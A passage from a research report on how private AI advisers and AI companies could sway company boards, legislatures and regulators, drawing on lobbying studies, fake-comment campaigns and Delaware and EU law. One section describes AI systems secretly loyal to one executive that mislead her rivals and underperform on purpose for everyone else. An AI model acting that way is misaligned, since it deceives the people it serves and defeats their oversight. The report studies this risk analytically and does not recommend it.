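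The table puts invented chances on the five steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Step | Without AI | With a private adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Learn who decides | 90% | 95% |
| Choose the moment | 60% | 70% |
| Shape what they know | 60% | 70% |
| Build a coalition | 30% | 35% |
| Offer acceptable terms | 70% | 80% |
| All five | 7% | 13% |

The adviser nearly doubles her chance, but she still fails about seven times in eight. If she already had the staff and the main investor on her side, so that the chance of building a coalition was 90%, she would succeed 20% of the time without AI and 34% with it. Having the coalition raises her chance more than having the adviser does, and the adviser adds more percentage points when she already has the coalition. On these assumptions, private advice mainly helps people who are already in a strong position.

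AI advice might be more useful to a group that needs secrecy than these figures show. A small group planning to remove a leader can't consult many people, because any of them might talk. The OpenAI directors gave Nadella no details even after the announcement, and he called the episode "amateur city". Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. A crisis consultant would probably have told the directors to prepare an explanation for staff and investors. An AI system running on computers the group controls can give the same advice without adding a person who could leak the plan. The group wouldn't need superhuman AI or exclusive access to a model, since an open-weight model would be enough.

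### Ministries and legislatures

More people can block a decision in a government than on a board. A minister may sign a contract that the finance ministry, government lawyers or a court then blocks, and officials have to follow published procedures. An AI adviser could help an insider work out which approvals she needs, since these are better documented than the alliances on a board. But winning one approval doesn't secure the next, and an election can replace the people she has won over.

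Timing may matter more in government than in a company. Forethought expects scrutiny to weaken in a war, a pandemic or a period of political instability, when a leader can justify adopting AI quickly under emergency powers. A company insider with a proposal already prepared could present it when a ministry had no time to compare alternatives. An AI system can prepare many proposals for crises that may never come with far less work than a human staff would need.

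A head of government, unlike a chief executive, could use cheap AI labour to enforce existing laws against opponents while ignoring the same offences by allies. Forethought notes that governments often don't fully use their legal powers because they have too few staff. The leader wouldn't need to persuade anyone to pass a new law, though judges could still stop selective prosecutions.

If the insider does need a new law, small improvements in persuasion can matter more than they do on a board. If 45 members of a 100-member chamber support a bill that needs 51 votes, at least six of the 55 opponents must switch for it to pass. If each opponent has a 5% chance of switching, independently of the others, the bill has about a 6% chance of passing. If a private system raises each opponent's chance to 10%, the bill's chance rises to about 48%. The same improvement raised the executive's chances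 only from 19% to 34% when she needed one of four opponents on her board.

However, legislators don't switch independently. They follow party leaders, and defecting publicly has consequences. If the 55 opponents vote as a bloc with a 10% chance of switching, the bill has a 10% chance of passing. The insider would then do better to focus on the party's leaders, who have professional advisers and many other people competing for their attention. A second chamber or a veto would further reduce her chances.

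### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) gave a reason to doubt the whole scenario in *AI as Normal Technology*. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They argued that much of the remaining forecasting error is due to chance, and that skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

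Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still holds, but only narrowly. AI roughly caught up with superforecasters and with Metaculus's professionals during 2026, but did not outperform them. Neither comparison includes a separate result for geopolitics, where Wang, Wang and Deng found that search helped models little. There is no evidence yet that accuracy has reached a limit. If AI has a clear and growing lead over teams of professionals by the end of 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about how close people were to that limit.

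Nobody has properly tested the prediction about persuasion. The 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers refutes a broader claim that trained people can match AI at persuasion, at least in typed conversation. But participants lost nothing by changing a rating, and many people would gladly give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to earlier tests on these grounds. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to talk people into serious harm, which no ethics board would allow.

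Even if both predictions are right, they offer boards limited protection, because an insider rarely has to persuade people to act against their interests. OpenAI's employees had good reasons to sign the letter, and Microsoft had good reasons to offer them jobs. The insider needs to find people whose interests already suit her and get them to act at the same time. Where interests conflict, she can change them with money, jobs or threats. Sutskever comes closest to an exception, since reversing himself didn't save his board seat, but he did it for a company he wanted to survive.

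### Advisers with an interest

Directors and ministers spend much of their working lives hearing from people who want something, and they learn to discount what they hear. Suppose a director thinks a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad for the company. The executive will always recommend a good proposal, but she will also recommend a bad one with probability b if it suits her. After hearing her recommendation, the director should think that the chance that the proposal is good is:

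1 / (1 + b)

If she would recommend only one bad proposal in five, her recommendation raises the director's estimate of the chance that the proposal is good from 50% to 83%. If she would recommend nine in ten, it raises the estimate to only 53%. Better writing can't make her more convincing if the director has no way of checking what she says. AI could help her overcome the director's doubts by supplying evidence that the director can check, or by finding someone with less at stake who agrees. Neither method works well for a bad proposal, which gives the director some protection.

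The usual reply is that an insider doesn't need to win the big argument if she can win many small decisions that nobody looks at closely, such as who joins a committee, what goes on an agenda, or how a contract defines a term. Suppose 200 such decisions come up each year, and a private adviser raises her success rate from 50% to 55%, so that she wins about 110 instead of 100. Someone with no advantage would do at least that well by luck about 9% of the time, so her opponents would struggle to notice. Over five years she would win about 550 out of 1,000. Someone with no advantage would win at least that many only about once in a thousand times, but by then her allies might control the committees that could have investigated.

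Small wins matter only if they build on one another. Choosing the people who choose the next directors makes later wins easier, but winning an argument about the travel budget doesn't. Deception also gets riskier with repetition. If each dishonest attempt has a 1% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of 200 is exposed is about 87%, and one discovery could turn the board against everything else the same person had proposed. Lawful influence carries no such risk, so a patient, honest-looking campaign is the more plausible version of the scenario.

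The OpenAI case gives the reply some support. Altman recovered his job in five days, but the loyalty and business ties that made this possible had taken years to develop. Even if he hadn't planned for a dispute with the board, his return suggests that long preparation can beat formal authority, and AI might make such preparation easier for people who do plan it.

### When rivals use the insider's system

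An insider at an AI company could also make her opponents' advice worse. Forethought warns that AI systems secretly loyal to one person could give opponents misleading advice on technical and strategic questions. They could also deliberately underperform for everyone except that person. The opponents would think they had a good adviser, and a bad answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

An AI supplier already has less dramatic ways to use its control over advice. It can set its chatbot's default instructions, decide which customers get the strongest model, or withdraw the service. If OpenAI's directors had typed their case against Altman into ChatGPT in 2023, the company he ran would have stored it.

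Officials sometimes act on AI output without checking it. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police, in England, admitted that a Microsoft chatbot had invented a football match that his force cited in a report on whether to admit an Israeli club's supporters to a game. The error was accidental, and outsiders eventually caught it because anyone could look up whether the match had taken place. No similar record exists for checking advice on whether a clause is risky or whether a director will stay loyal.

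Making a widely used system lie for one person would currently be difficult. Forethought accepts that it takes a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice, and that current deceptive models are crude and easy to detect. Forethought expects this to change if AI systems take over AI research, because an executive could then order the work without involving another human. Until then, a chief executive who wanted to bias her company's product would have to trust employees with a secret that could drive away customers and destroy the business.

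The simplest defence is to use several suppliers. If a board consults three independent advisers, and each has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that two or more are compromised is 2.8%. If the three products run on the same underlying model, the chance is 10% again, so the board has to ask what each product is built on. Forethought recommends that armed forces likewise use systems from several independent projects to develop their AI, and that legislatures and oversight bodies, as well as the executive branch, have access to strategic capabilities.

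Using several suppliers wouldn't help if their executives all wanted the same thing from a government. Rival firms' products might all lean the same way on whether to regulate AI companies, for example, even if the firms hadn't conspired. Monitoring is also difficult. Forethought notes that some misuse looks much like lawful activity such as lobbying, and a pattern may appear only across many separate sessions.

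## How do AI companies use AI and expertise to shape law?

AI companies already try to influence governments lawfully by lobbying legislators, commenting on proposed rules, donating to political campaigns and offering their expertise to the people writing laws. Much of this leaves a public record, unlike private advice to an executive, so it is useful for studying what a private AI system could add.

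### Lobbying as free labour

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that the evidence doesn't fit the common view of lobbying as buying votes or changing minds. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, avoid opponents and seldom approach the undecided. Political action committees, which pass donations to candidates, also give most to candidates already on their side. One careful attempt to trace money to votes implied that farm groups had won votes on a 1985 farm bill by increasing their contributions by only $180 during the debate, a suspiciously low price. Legislators also don't depend on lobbyists for arguments, because they hear from party leaders, colleagues, the White House and constituents too.

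Hall and Deardorff explain lobbying as free labour for legislators who already share the lobbyist's goals. Influencing policy takes work, and a legislator has limited time and staff. She cares about many issues, some more than others, while a lobbyist specialises in a few. He can therefore write policy analysis, draft an amendment, supply material for a speech or estimate how colleagues will vote. This help lets her do more towards her goals without changing them.

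In the model, a legislator divides a budget of effort between issues. Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours a month for legislation and spends 10% of them on AI policy. If a lobbyist gives her ten hours of finished work, such as a speech she had already decided to make, she has the equivalent of 110 hours. If she still spends 10% on AI policy, that issue gains only one hour and her other priorities gain nine.

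Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying is closer to a matching grant, in which the lobbyist's help grows with the legislator's own effort. If a lobbyist works one hour for every hour a legislator's staff spend on AI policy, ten staff hours produce 20 hours of work. The issue gains ten hours instead of one, for the same ten hours of the lobbyist's time. The offer might also tempt the legislator to move staff from other issues to AI policy.

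This model predicts that lobbyists will give the most help to their strongest allies, especially those who can get the most done, such as committee chairs. It also explains why legislators welcome research groups that have no money for campaigns. Deception plays little part in the model, and Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist's career in Congress. The most persuasive chatbots also made more false claims, so they might be a liability there.

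### What AI would make cheaper

AI could do much of this work for less. If it cut the cost of a lobbyist's hour by 80%, he could add five hours of his own to each staff hour for the price of one. The senator's ten staff hours would then come with 50 of his, making 60 hours of work on AI policy. But her staff would have to read and check all his work, which limits how much help she can use.

Legislators' staff can use AI, which makes lobbyists' labour less valuable to them, but they would still lack information that no public model has. Hall and Deardorff distinguish policy analysis from political intelligence, such as how a colleague plans to vote. AI can largely produce policy analysis from documents, while lobbyists mostly get political intelligence through their contacts. AI companies also know what their unreleased models can do, and legislators usually can't test those models. A company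 that shares this knowledge gives its allies something rival lobbyists can't match, and it chooses what to leave out.

Cheaper labour may help other groups more than it helps AI companies. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) suggests that it could make lobbying more affordable for non-profits and individual citizens, but adds that campaign donations arguably matter more than any writing task. If both sides become equally more effective, their chances stay the same under the contest formula used earlier for a boardroom fight.

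### Can AI do a lobbyist's work?

Nay gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model from November 2022, summaries of bills in the US Congress and descriptions of public companies, and asked it whether each bill was relevant to the company. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases. Always answering "not relevant" would have been right in 70.9%, or about 20 fewer cases. The model that text-davinci-003 replaced was right in only 52.2%.

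For each relevant bill, the new model also wrote a letter to the bill's sponsor. Its first letter for the drug company Alkermes supported a bill to let the government negotiate drug prices, and Nay judged that the letter's proposed changes didn't suit the company. He then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and that the letter should give broader reasons for its proposals. The new letter asked negotiators to take research costs into account. Hiding the profit motive this way is manipulation under the definition used here. The experiment did not test whether the letters would persuade legislators.

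*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) had six models write the reasons for 15 changes to Romanian law, five times each. Another language model graded how closely their answers matched the official reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-chat and GPT-5-mini averaged between 4.63 and 4.64 out of 5, and the other three models averaged between 3.75 and 4.00. GPT-5-mini did as well as the larger GPT-5-chat, so a bigger private model might not write better explanations. However, explaining a change that someone else drafted is easier than wording a law that will hold up in court. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) concludes that commercial models are still limited in their ability to draft law, although models with specialised training can write impressive legal documents.

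The largest test concerns US federal regulations. Agencies usually publish a draft rule, invite public comments and consider them before deciding. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments on proposals from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They then asked language models how a set of proposed rules should change. Only 18% to 30% of the models' suggestions matched points that people had raised. The models' criticism was broad, with few of the citations, specific details and personal experiences that people supplied.

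The low match doesn't prove that the models' advice was bad, because a suggestion can be good even if nobody else made it. A company's lobbyist could also make the model's comments more specific by giving it facts about the business. But most of the models leaned towards government and industry commenters, overlapping with up to 68% of the government's claims. They agreed least often with labour unions, overlapping with as little as 26% of their claims. Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person didn't remove this lean.

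At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, so a model's lean could affect which objections officials notice. Spangher and colleagues measured the models' lean but did not examine whether any company intended it.

AI seems better at tracking changes in legal texts. Spangher and colleagues built a dataset by having language models pick out individual requirements in proposed and final rules, then using software to match them. In 6,954 cases with both versions, 57% of the proposed requirements survived in some form. People who checked samples from each step agreed with the model's labels 95% of the time. A lobbyist could use the same method to learn which arguments each agency tends to accept. The method relied on models that anyone can use, so private access would add little here.

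### Comments on proposed rules

Comments can influence an agency's requirements. Among comments that the software matched to a requirement the agency later changed, the agency directly adopted wording from about 11% and paraphrased another 12%. For requirements the agency added, the figures were 26% and 32%.

Most comments do less well than these figures suggest, because the figures leave out comments with no matching change. The software extracted 13.6 million claims from the comments and linked them to requirements in final rules about 494,000 times, so at most 3.6% of claims had a link. An agency might also have chosen the same words without the comment. Still, courts expect federal agencies to respond to significant comments, so a specific, well-supported objection has an advantage over thousands of vague ones.

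Other campaigns rely on the volume of comments instead. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted on two rules to encourage switching from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules set sales targets for heat pumps, rising from 30% in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance. The agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with the fewer than ten comments it typically gets on an agenda item.

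The Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the gas utility SoCalGas. After the article appeared, CiviClick's chief executive said that AI had not written these emails, although the company uses AI in other campaigns. He wouldn't explain how the company had produced them, so AI's role remains disputed.

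It is also unclear how many of the emails were genuine. The agency contacted 172 of the named senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed sending a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive suggested the three people might have forgotten. But one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written, and several messages under different names came from the same address.

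The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. According to the Los Angeles Times, people inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article in the same newspaper, says the emails "seemingly worked".

Several other factors could explain the vote. CalMatters (2025) attributed it mostly to concerns about affordability, and LAist reported that some members cited a federal prosecutor's threat to sue. SoCalGas and its allies had already weakened and delayed the rules through ordinary lobbying, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades*. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. About 250 people attended the meeting in person or online, many of them worried about the cost, according to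 Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Two of the seven members who voted no would have had to change sides for the rules to pass, and nobody can say whether they would have done so without the emails.

The board then sent the rules back to a committee, and the older versions stayed in force (South Coast AQMD, *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121*). The agenda for the board's December meeting included an amendment to one of them, the furnace rule (South Coast AQMD, 2025).

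Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people whose names appeared on emails opposing air-quality rules denied sending them. The campaign used Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that legislators asked for an investigation into both Californian campaigns. In North Carolina, county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders knew nothing about them.

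These campaigns served gas interests, but AI companies could use the same method. The method doesn't require a superior model, since state legislators answered GPT-3's letters about as often as students' letters in 2020. Officials have long dealt with mass campaigns by grouping near-identical letters. The Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments in one 2017 proceeding, many copied from a template. Grouping becomes harder if AI words each letter differently.

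### What AI companies spend

Companies report their federal lobbying spending to Congress every quarter. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) calculates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. Specialist AI companies spend less, but their spending is growing fast.

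| Company | Federal lobbying, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million |
| Alphabet | $4.1 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million |

The table's figures come from *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026), a summary of the filings published by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives the same amounts for Anthropic and OpenAI. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's total for the half-year, over $3.5 million, already exceeded its total for 2025. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among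 other subjects, and that its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

Another campaign group, Issue One, counted 324 lobbyists working for the six companies in the table during the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress (*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day*, 2026).

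By April, the industry had put more than $190 million into super PACs for the 2026 midterms, according to Tech Oversight Project. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give money directly to candidates. The $190 million is more than ten times what the six companies spent on federal lobbying in the first quarter. Both groups campaign against the industry's influence, but this affects their language more than their counts of public filings.

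Lobbying costs these companies little compared with training models. Anthropic's lobbying spending for half a year was less than 0.5% of the $1 billion or more that the largest training runs may cost by 2027. The cost of lobbyists' time is therefore unlikely to limit a leading AI company, so using AI to do the same work for less money would help it little. A system that did the work better could still be valuable.

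### An Illinois law from proposal to signature

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) shows what companies can get from a legislature that has already decided to regulate them. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and to report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following laws in California and New York.

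The two leading AI companies supported the bill. In April 2026 OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a state Senate committee that the company thought the federal government was best placed to regulate frontier AI, but that matching state laws could help create a national approach. Large developers feared a patchwork of state rules, according to a Capitol News Illinois account in the Springfield Business Journal. In May TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to mandatory outside audits because no national standards existed for judging AI safety.

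Legislators then amended the bill. According to the Daily Herald, the changes responded to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the campaign group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency.

| Question | What companies and others wanted | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Federal or state rules | OpenAI preferred federal rules but would accept matching state ones | Follows the California and New York model |
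| Outside audits | TechNet objected to them | Requires them every year |
| Terms of the audits | Anthropic and three others raised concerns | Clarifies who can audit and what they examine, and protects company secrets |
| Starting date | Accounts of the bill don't say who wanted a delay | Postpones audits until January 2028 |
| Enforcement | Accounts of the bill don't say who wanted to rule out private lawsuits | Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, up to $3 million per repeat violation |

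The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, with Anthropic's representatives present. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most of the law takes effect in January 2027, a year before the audits begin.

The companies got acceptable terms, though not everything they wanted. The audits check whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good enough. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, pointed out that a company could pass an audit and still release something risky. The law also stops cities and counties from making their own AI rules, which suits companies worried about facing different rules in different places, although this doesn't prove they asked for it.

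Comparing Illinois with New York suggests that the AI industry has more influence over legislation when it is united. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. Capitol News Illinois reports instead that New York kept a single audit for newly qualifying companies. In Illinois, where Anthropic and OpenAI backed the bill, the rest of the industry failed to remove the annual audits. With only two states to compare, differences between the legislatures could explain the outcomes just as well.

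The episode partly fits Hall and Deardorff's model. The sponsors already wanted the law, and outsiders helped them improve it. Wisor, whose group had no product to sell, was among those who shaped it. The episode also shows how a company's private knowledge can enter a debate. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model when he argued that the dangers were real. Legislators had to rely largely on Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do.

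### Does the money win results?

Hall and Deardorff report that decades of lobbying research have produced inconsistent findings, and the evidence that contributions buy votes is at best mixed. This seems to suggest that people should worry less about AI companies' spending than its size implies.

But if lobbying mainly helps allies, studies of votes can miss its effect. Suppose a lobbyist's help doubles the work that the senator's office does on AI policy, and the extra work produces an amendment that delays an audit by a year. She would have voted for the bill anyway, so a study comparing votes with spending would find no effect. Researchers would have to measure legislators' effort and examine the wording of the final law. Such a study might detect gains like the Illinois amendments, but several groups raised concerns at once, so no one can say how much Anthropic alone achieved.

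Opponents' efforts can also hide the effect of a company's attempts to shape law. If companies and campaigners both give their allies more help, their efforts can cancel out, so an AI company might spend heavily just to maintain its influence.

A private AI system would change this only if it gave an AI company something its opponents' systems couldn't. Persuasion is less useful than the experiments suggest, because lobbyists seldom try to change opponents' minds. A system that made this easy and reliable might make persuasion more useful, though party loyalty would remain an obstacle. Finding an ambiguity in a 200-page bill, or drafting a definition that exempts one company's products, doesn't require persuading opponents. An ally who trusts the company might propose the text without realizing its effect.

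Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies already use unreleased models for this work. Nothing technical stops a policy team from using a model that its colleagues use internally, but the reported uses of Anthropic's "Model 2" don't show whether the company's lobbyists used it. Federal lobbying reports cover money, subjects and the offices contacted, but not the tools lobbyists use. A company could draft every memo and amendment with a private model, and the legislators who received them would see only well-written work from a lobbyist they trusted.

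## Which laws and company rules limit this kind of influence?

Most of the influence described so far is legal. An executive may hire a highly skilled speechwriter to win over her board, and no general rule in the United States or the European Union stops her from using an AI system instead. The law forbids particular methods, such as lying, hiding a personal interest or paying for a decision. It forbids more of these methods when the target is a company director than when the target is a senator or a voter.

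### Directors and the duty of candour

Directors and officers owe their company fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty means putting the company's interests above their own, and care means informing themselves before they decide. Delaware's courts have shaped most American law on the subject because many large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated there.

The duty of loyalty includes candour towards the board. In *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020, text on Justia), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors and officers may not use "superior information or knowledge to mislead others" who have fiduciary duties of their own. The wording comes from a 1989 takeover case, but it could also cover an insider with a private AI system, who would be allowed to know more than her colleagues as long as she didn't mislead them.

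People can also mislead by withholding information. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), a parent company wanted to buy out the other shareholders of its subsidiary. Two of the subsidiary's directors used the subsidiary's data to study what price would suit the parent, and shared the study with the parent but not with their fellow directors. The court found a breach of the duty of candour. An executive who used a private model to work out what a favoured buyer should pay, and kept the answer from her board, would be in a similar position. A private forecast of how each director will vote is different, because the directors don't need it to decide what is good for the company.

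*Haley* shows how much insiders must reveal about their own interests. John Haley, chief executive of the consultancy Towers Watson, was negotiating a merger with the insurance broker Willis. The board knew he would run the combined company and earn more. During the talks, an investor in Willis showed him a pay proposal that could have raised his long-term share awards from about $24 million over three years to more than $140 million. Shareholders who sued alleged that he never told the board about the proposal, and then settled for the smallest improvement in terms that would win shareholders' votes.

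A lower court dismissed the case because the board already knew about the conflict and the proposal wasn't binding. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It asked whether Haley had a material interest in the deal, whether he had failed to disclose it, and whether a reasonable director would have found it significant. One of the five judges dissented. The ruling let the case go ahead but did not find that Haley had done wrong. For the executive, this means it isn't always enough that her directors know she wants to keep her job. If an investor has offered her a large sum to survive the vote, she should tell them.

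### When deceiving a board becomes fraud

Courts usually defer to a board's decision, but not if someone has corrupted the way the board made it. In Stuhlmiller and Mammarella (2021), in *Three Opinions on Fraud on the Board*, two Delaware lawyers list what shareholders must allege for a court to examine the fairness of a deal on this ground:

- a director or officer with a material personal interest
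- an inattentive board
- deception of the board by that person
- deception about something material
- an effect on how the board reached its decision

The best-documented example is the sale of Mindbody, a software company, to the private equity firm Vista for $36.50 a share in 2019. *In re Mindbody, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (Valihura, 2024), a Delaware Supreme Court opinion, describes how the founder and chief executive, Richard Stollmeyer, helped Vista get ahead of other bidders. He needed cash, and he admired Vista. At a meeting in September 2018, without the board's permission, he told Vista that he wanted to find a "good home" for his company. The next day, he gave the board only a partial account of the meeting.

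When Vista expressed interest in October, Mindbody's CEO waited eight days before telling all the directors. He later tipped Vista off that a formal sale was coming, which let it make a firm offer in early December, when other bidders had barely started. The trial judge found that the board had been "in the dark" and that Vista would have paid $37.50 a share without his help, $1 more than it did, so he owed shareholders the difference. The lawyers Bookout and Carper (2023) call this a "rare decision" in *Court Finds Mindbody CEO Liable Under Revlon* because it made an officer personally liable. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling against him in December 2024.

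Stollmeyer did all of this without AI, but he would have been just as liable if an AI adviser had planned every step, because the breach lay in what he hid and whom he favoured. He also had an adviser compile a dossier on Luxor, an investment firm that opposed a quick sale. The court mentioned the dossier as background but did not include it among its reasons for finding him disloyal. Studying an opponent closely therefore seems to be lawful by itself.

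Officers don't have to report every conversation to the board. *Del. Chancery Rejects Fraud on the Board Claims* (Jenkins, 2025) describes a case in which shareholders accused five officers of the drug company Paratek of stalling a sale for nearly two years to increase their bonuses. The judge dismissed the claims partly because the shareholders hadn't alleged that the officers tried to conceal their early contacts with the buyer, or shown why those general discussions mattered.

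Outsiders who benefit from the deception are harder to hold liable. The Supreme Court overturned a ruling that Vista had aided Stollmeyer in misleading shareholders. However, Stuhlmiller and Mammarella describe a 2021 case in which a judge said that a financial adviser accused of leaking bid information could itself be liable for defrauding the board. A court might extend this reasoning to an AI company that secretly made its product mislead a customer's directors, but the court would have to treat a software supplier like a hired adviser.

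### What protects directors, and what doesn't

Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *Board of directors*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. If the executive's AI-written memo deceives her directors, they will probably escape liability and she won't. But this protection gives them less reason to check the memo.

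The law is less clear when a director relies directly on a chatbot. The section refers to officers, employees and "any other person", and a chatbot is none of these. A cautious board could have an employee or outside firm check the chatbot's answers and present them as their own report.

The executive can protect herself through disclosure. Under section 144, a court can't award damages over an officer's personal interest in a transaction if all the directors know the material facts and a disinterested majority approves in good faith and without gross negligence. This doesn't help her if the directors would reject her plan once they knew about it.

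Lawsuits also come late. The final ruling came more than six years after Stollmeyer met Vista in September 2018, and the sale stood. The award was more than $35 million before interest, but a penalty deters someone only if its expected cost exceeds the gain. If the executive thinks she has a 30% chance of being caught and losing in court, a $35 million award has an expected cost of $10.5 million. Control of a leading AI company could be worth far more to her. The risk of losing her job and reputation would also help deter her, and a board that catches her early can dismiss her without a lawsuit.

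In the United States, when a company with publicly registered shares asks its shareholders to vote, Rule 14a-9 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also forbids statements that are false or misleading about a material fact, including through omission. Shareholders sued Haley under federal law over the same undisclosed pay talks, and an appeals court revived that case too. The rule doesn't cover a private conversation between an executive and her directors, or a vote at a company whose shares aren't registered.

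### Officials

The executive owes officials no fiduciary duty, so different rules apply to her dealings with them. Federal law makes it a crime to corruptly offer a federal official something of value to influence an official act. Giving an official good arguments isn't bribery, even if a very capable AI produced them, but giving the official free access to a powerful private model in return for a decision might be.

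Prosecutors once charged officials and executives who hid personal interests with fraud for depriving the public or their employers of "honest services". In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), a case about the former chief executive of Enron, the Supreme Court limited this kind of fraud to bribes and kickbacks, excluding undisclosed self-dealing. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), it held that arranging a meeting for a donor isn't by itself an official act. In *Percoco v. United States* (2023), it overturned the conviction of a former aide to New York's governor because the jury instructions were too vague about when a private person with political influence owes the public honest services.

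A government insider who secretly uses an exclusive AI system to advance his career, without taking or paying a bribe, probably doesn't commit honest-services fraud. A separate law bars most federal executive officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, but it exempts the president and vice-president.

Ordinary fraud law is also a poor fit for lies about policy because it protects money and property. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the defendants had closed lanes on the George Washington Bridge to punish a mayor and invented a traffic study as cover. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out their fraud convictions because they hadn't been trying to obtain money or property.

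The federal false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, fills part of this gap. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement on a matter before a federal agency risks up to five years in prison, even if not under oath. For Congress, the law covers only administrative matters, such as required filings, and formal investigations or reviews. A false claim in an ordinary lobbying email to a senator therefore usually falls outside it, and the main deterrent is damage to the lobbyist's reputation.

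The Lobbying Disclosure Act, under which companies file quarterly lobbying reports, does not cover campaigns that urge the public to write to officials. It also defines a lobbyist as an individual who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying. If software made most of a company's contacts, fewer of its people might meet that definition. It is uncertain how a court would treat this.

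### Voters

The EU regulates paid political messages more strictly than the United States does. Since October 2025, its Regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has required a label showing who paid for an advertisement and whether the advertiser targeted it. Online targeting with personal data requires the person's explicit consent, and the regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions or religion. It covers messages meant to influence legislation as well as elections, so a company's paid campaign against an AI bill could need labels. It is less clear whether a chatbot's replies would count as advertising.

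American rules are narrower. In January 2024, robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. The ruling covers calls but not typed conversations, where the evidence of AI persuasion is strongest. In 2025, the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to follow the commission's reading of that law.

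The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits laws against political deception. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that false statements have no constitutional protection. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material after a man who makes parody videos challenged it. Legislators can still target narrower harms, such as fraud or lies about when and where to vote.

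### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act is the closest thing to a general ban on AI manipulation. It took effect on 2 February 2025, and the penalties for breaking it took effect on 2 August, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

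Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists four conditions that must all hold. The table shows how they apply to a chatbot that poses as a small shareholder and argues with a European company's director before a vote.

| Condition | Does the chatbot meet it? |
|---|---|
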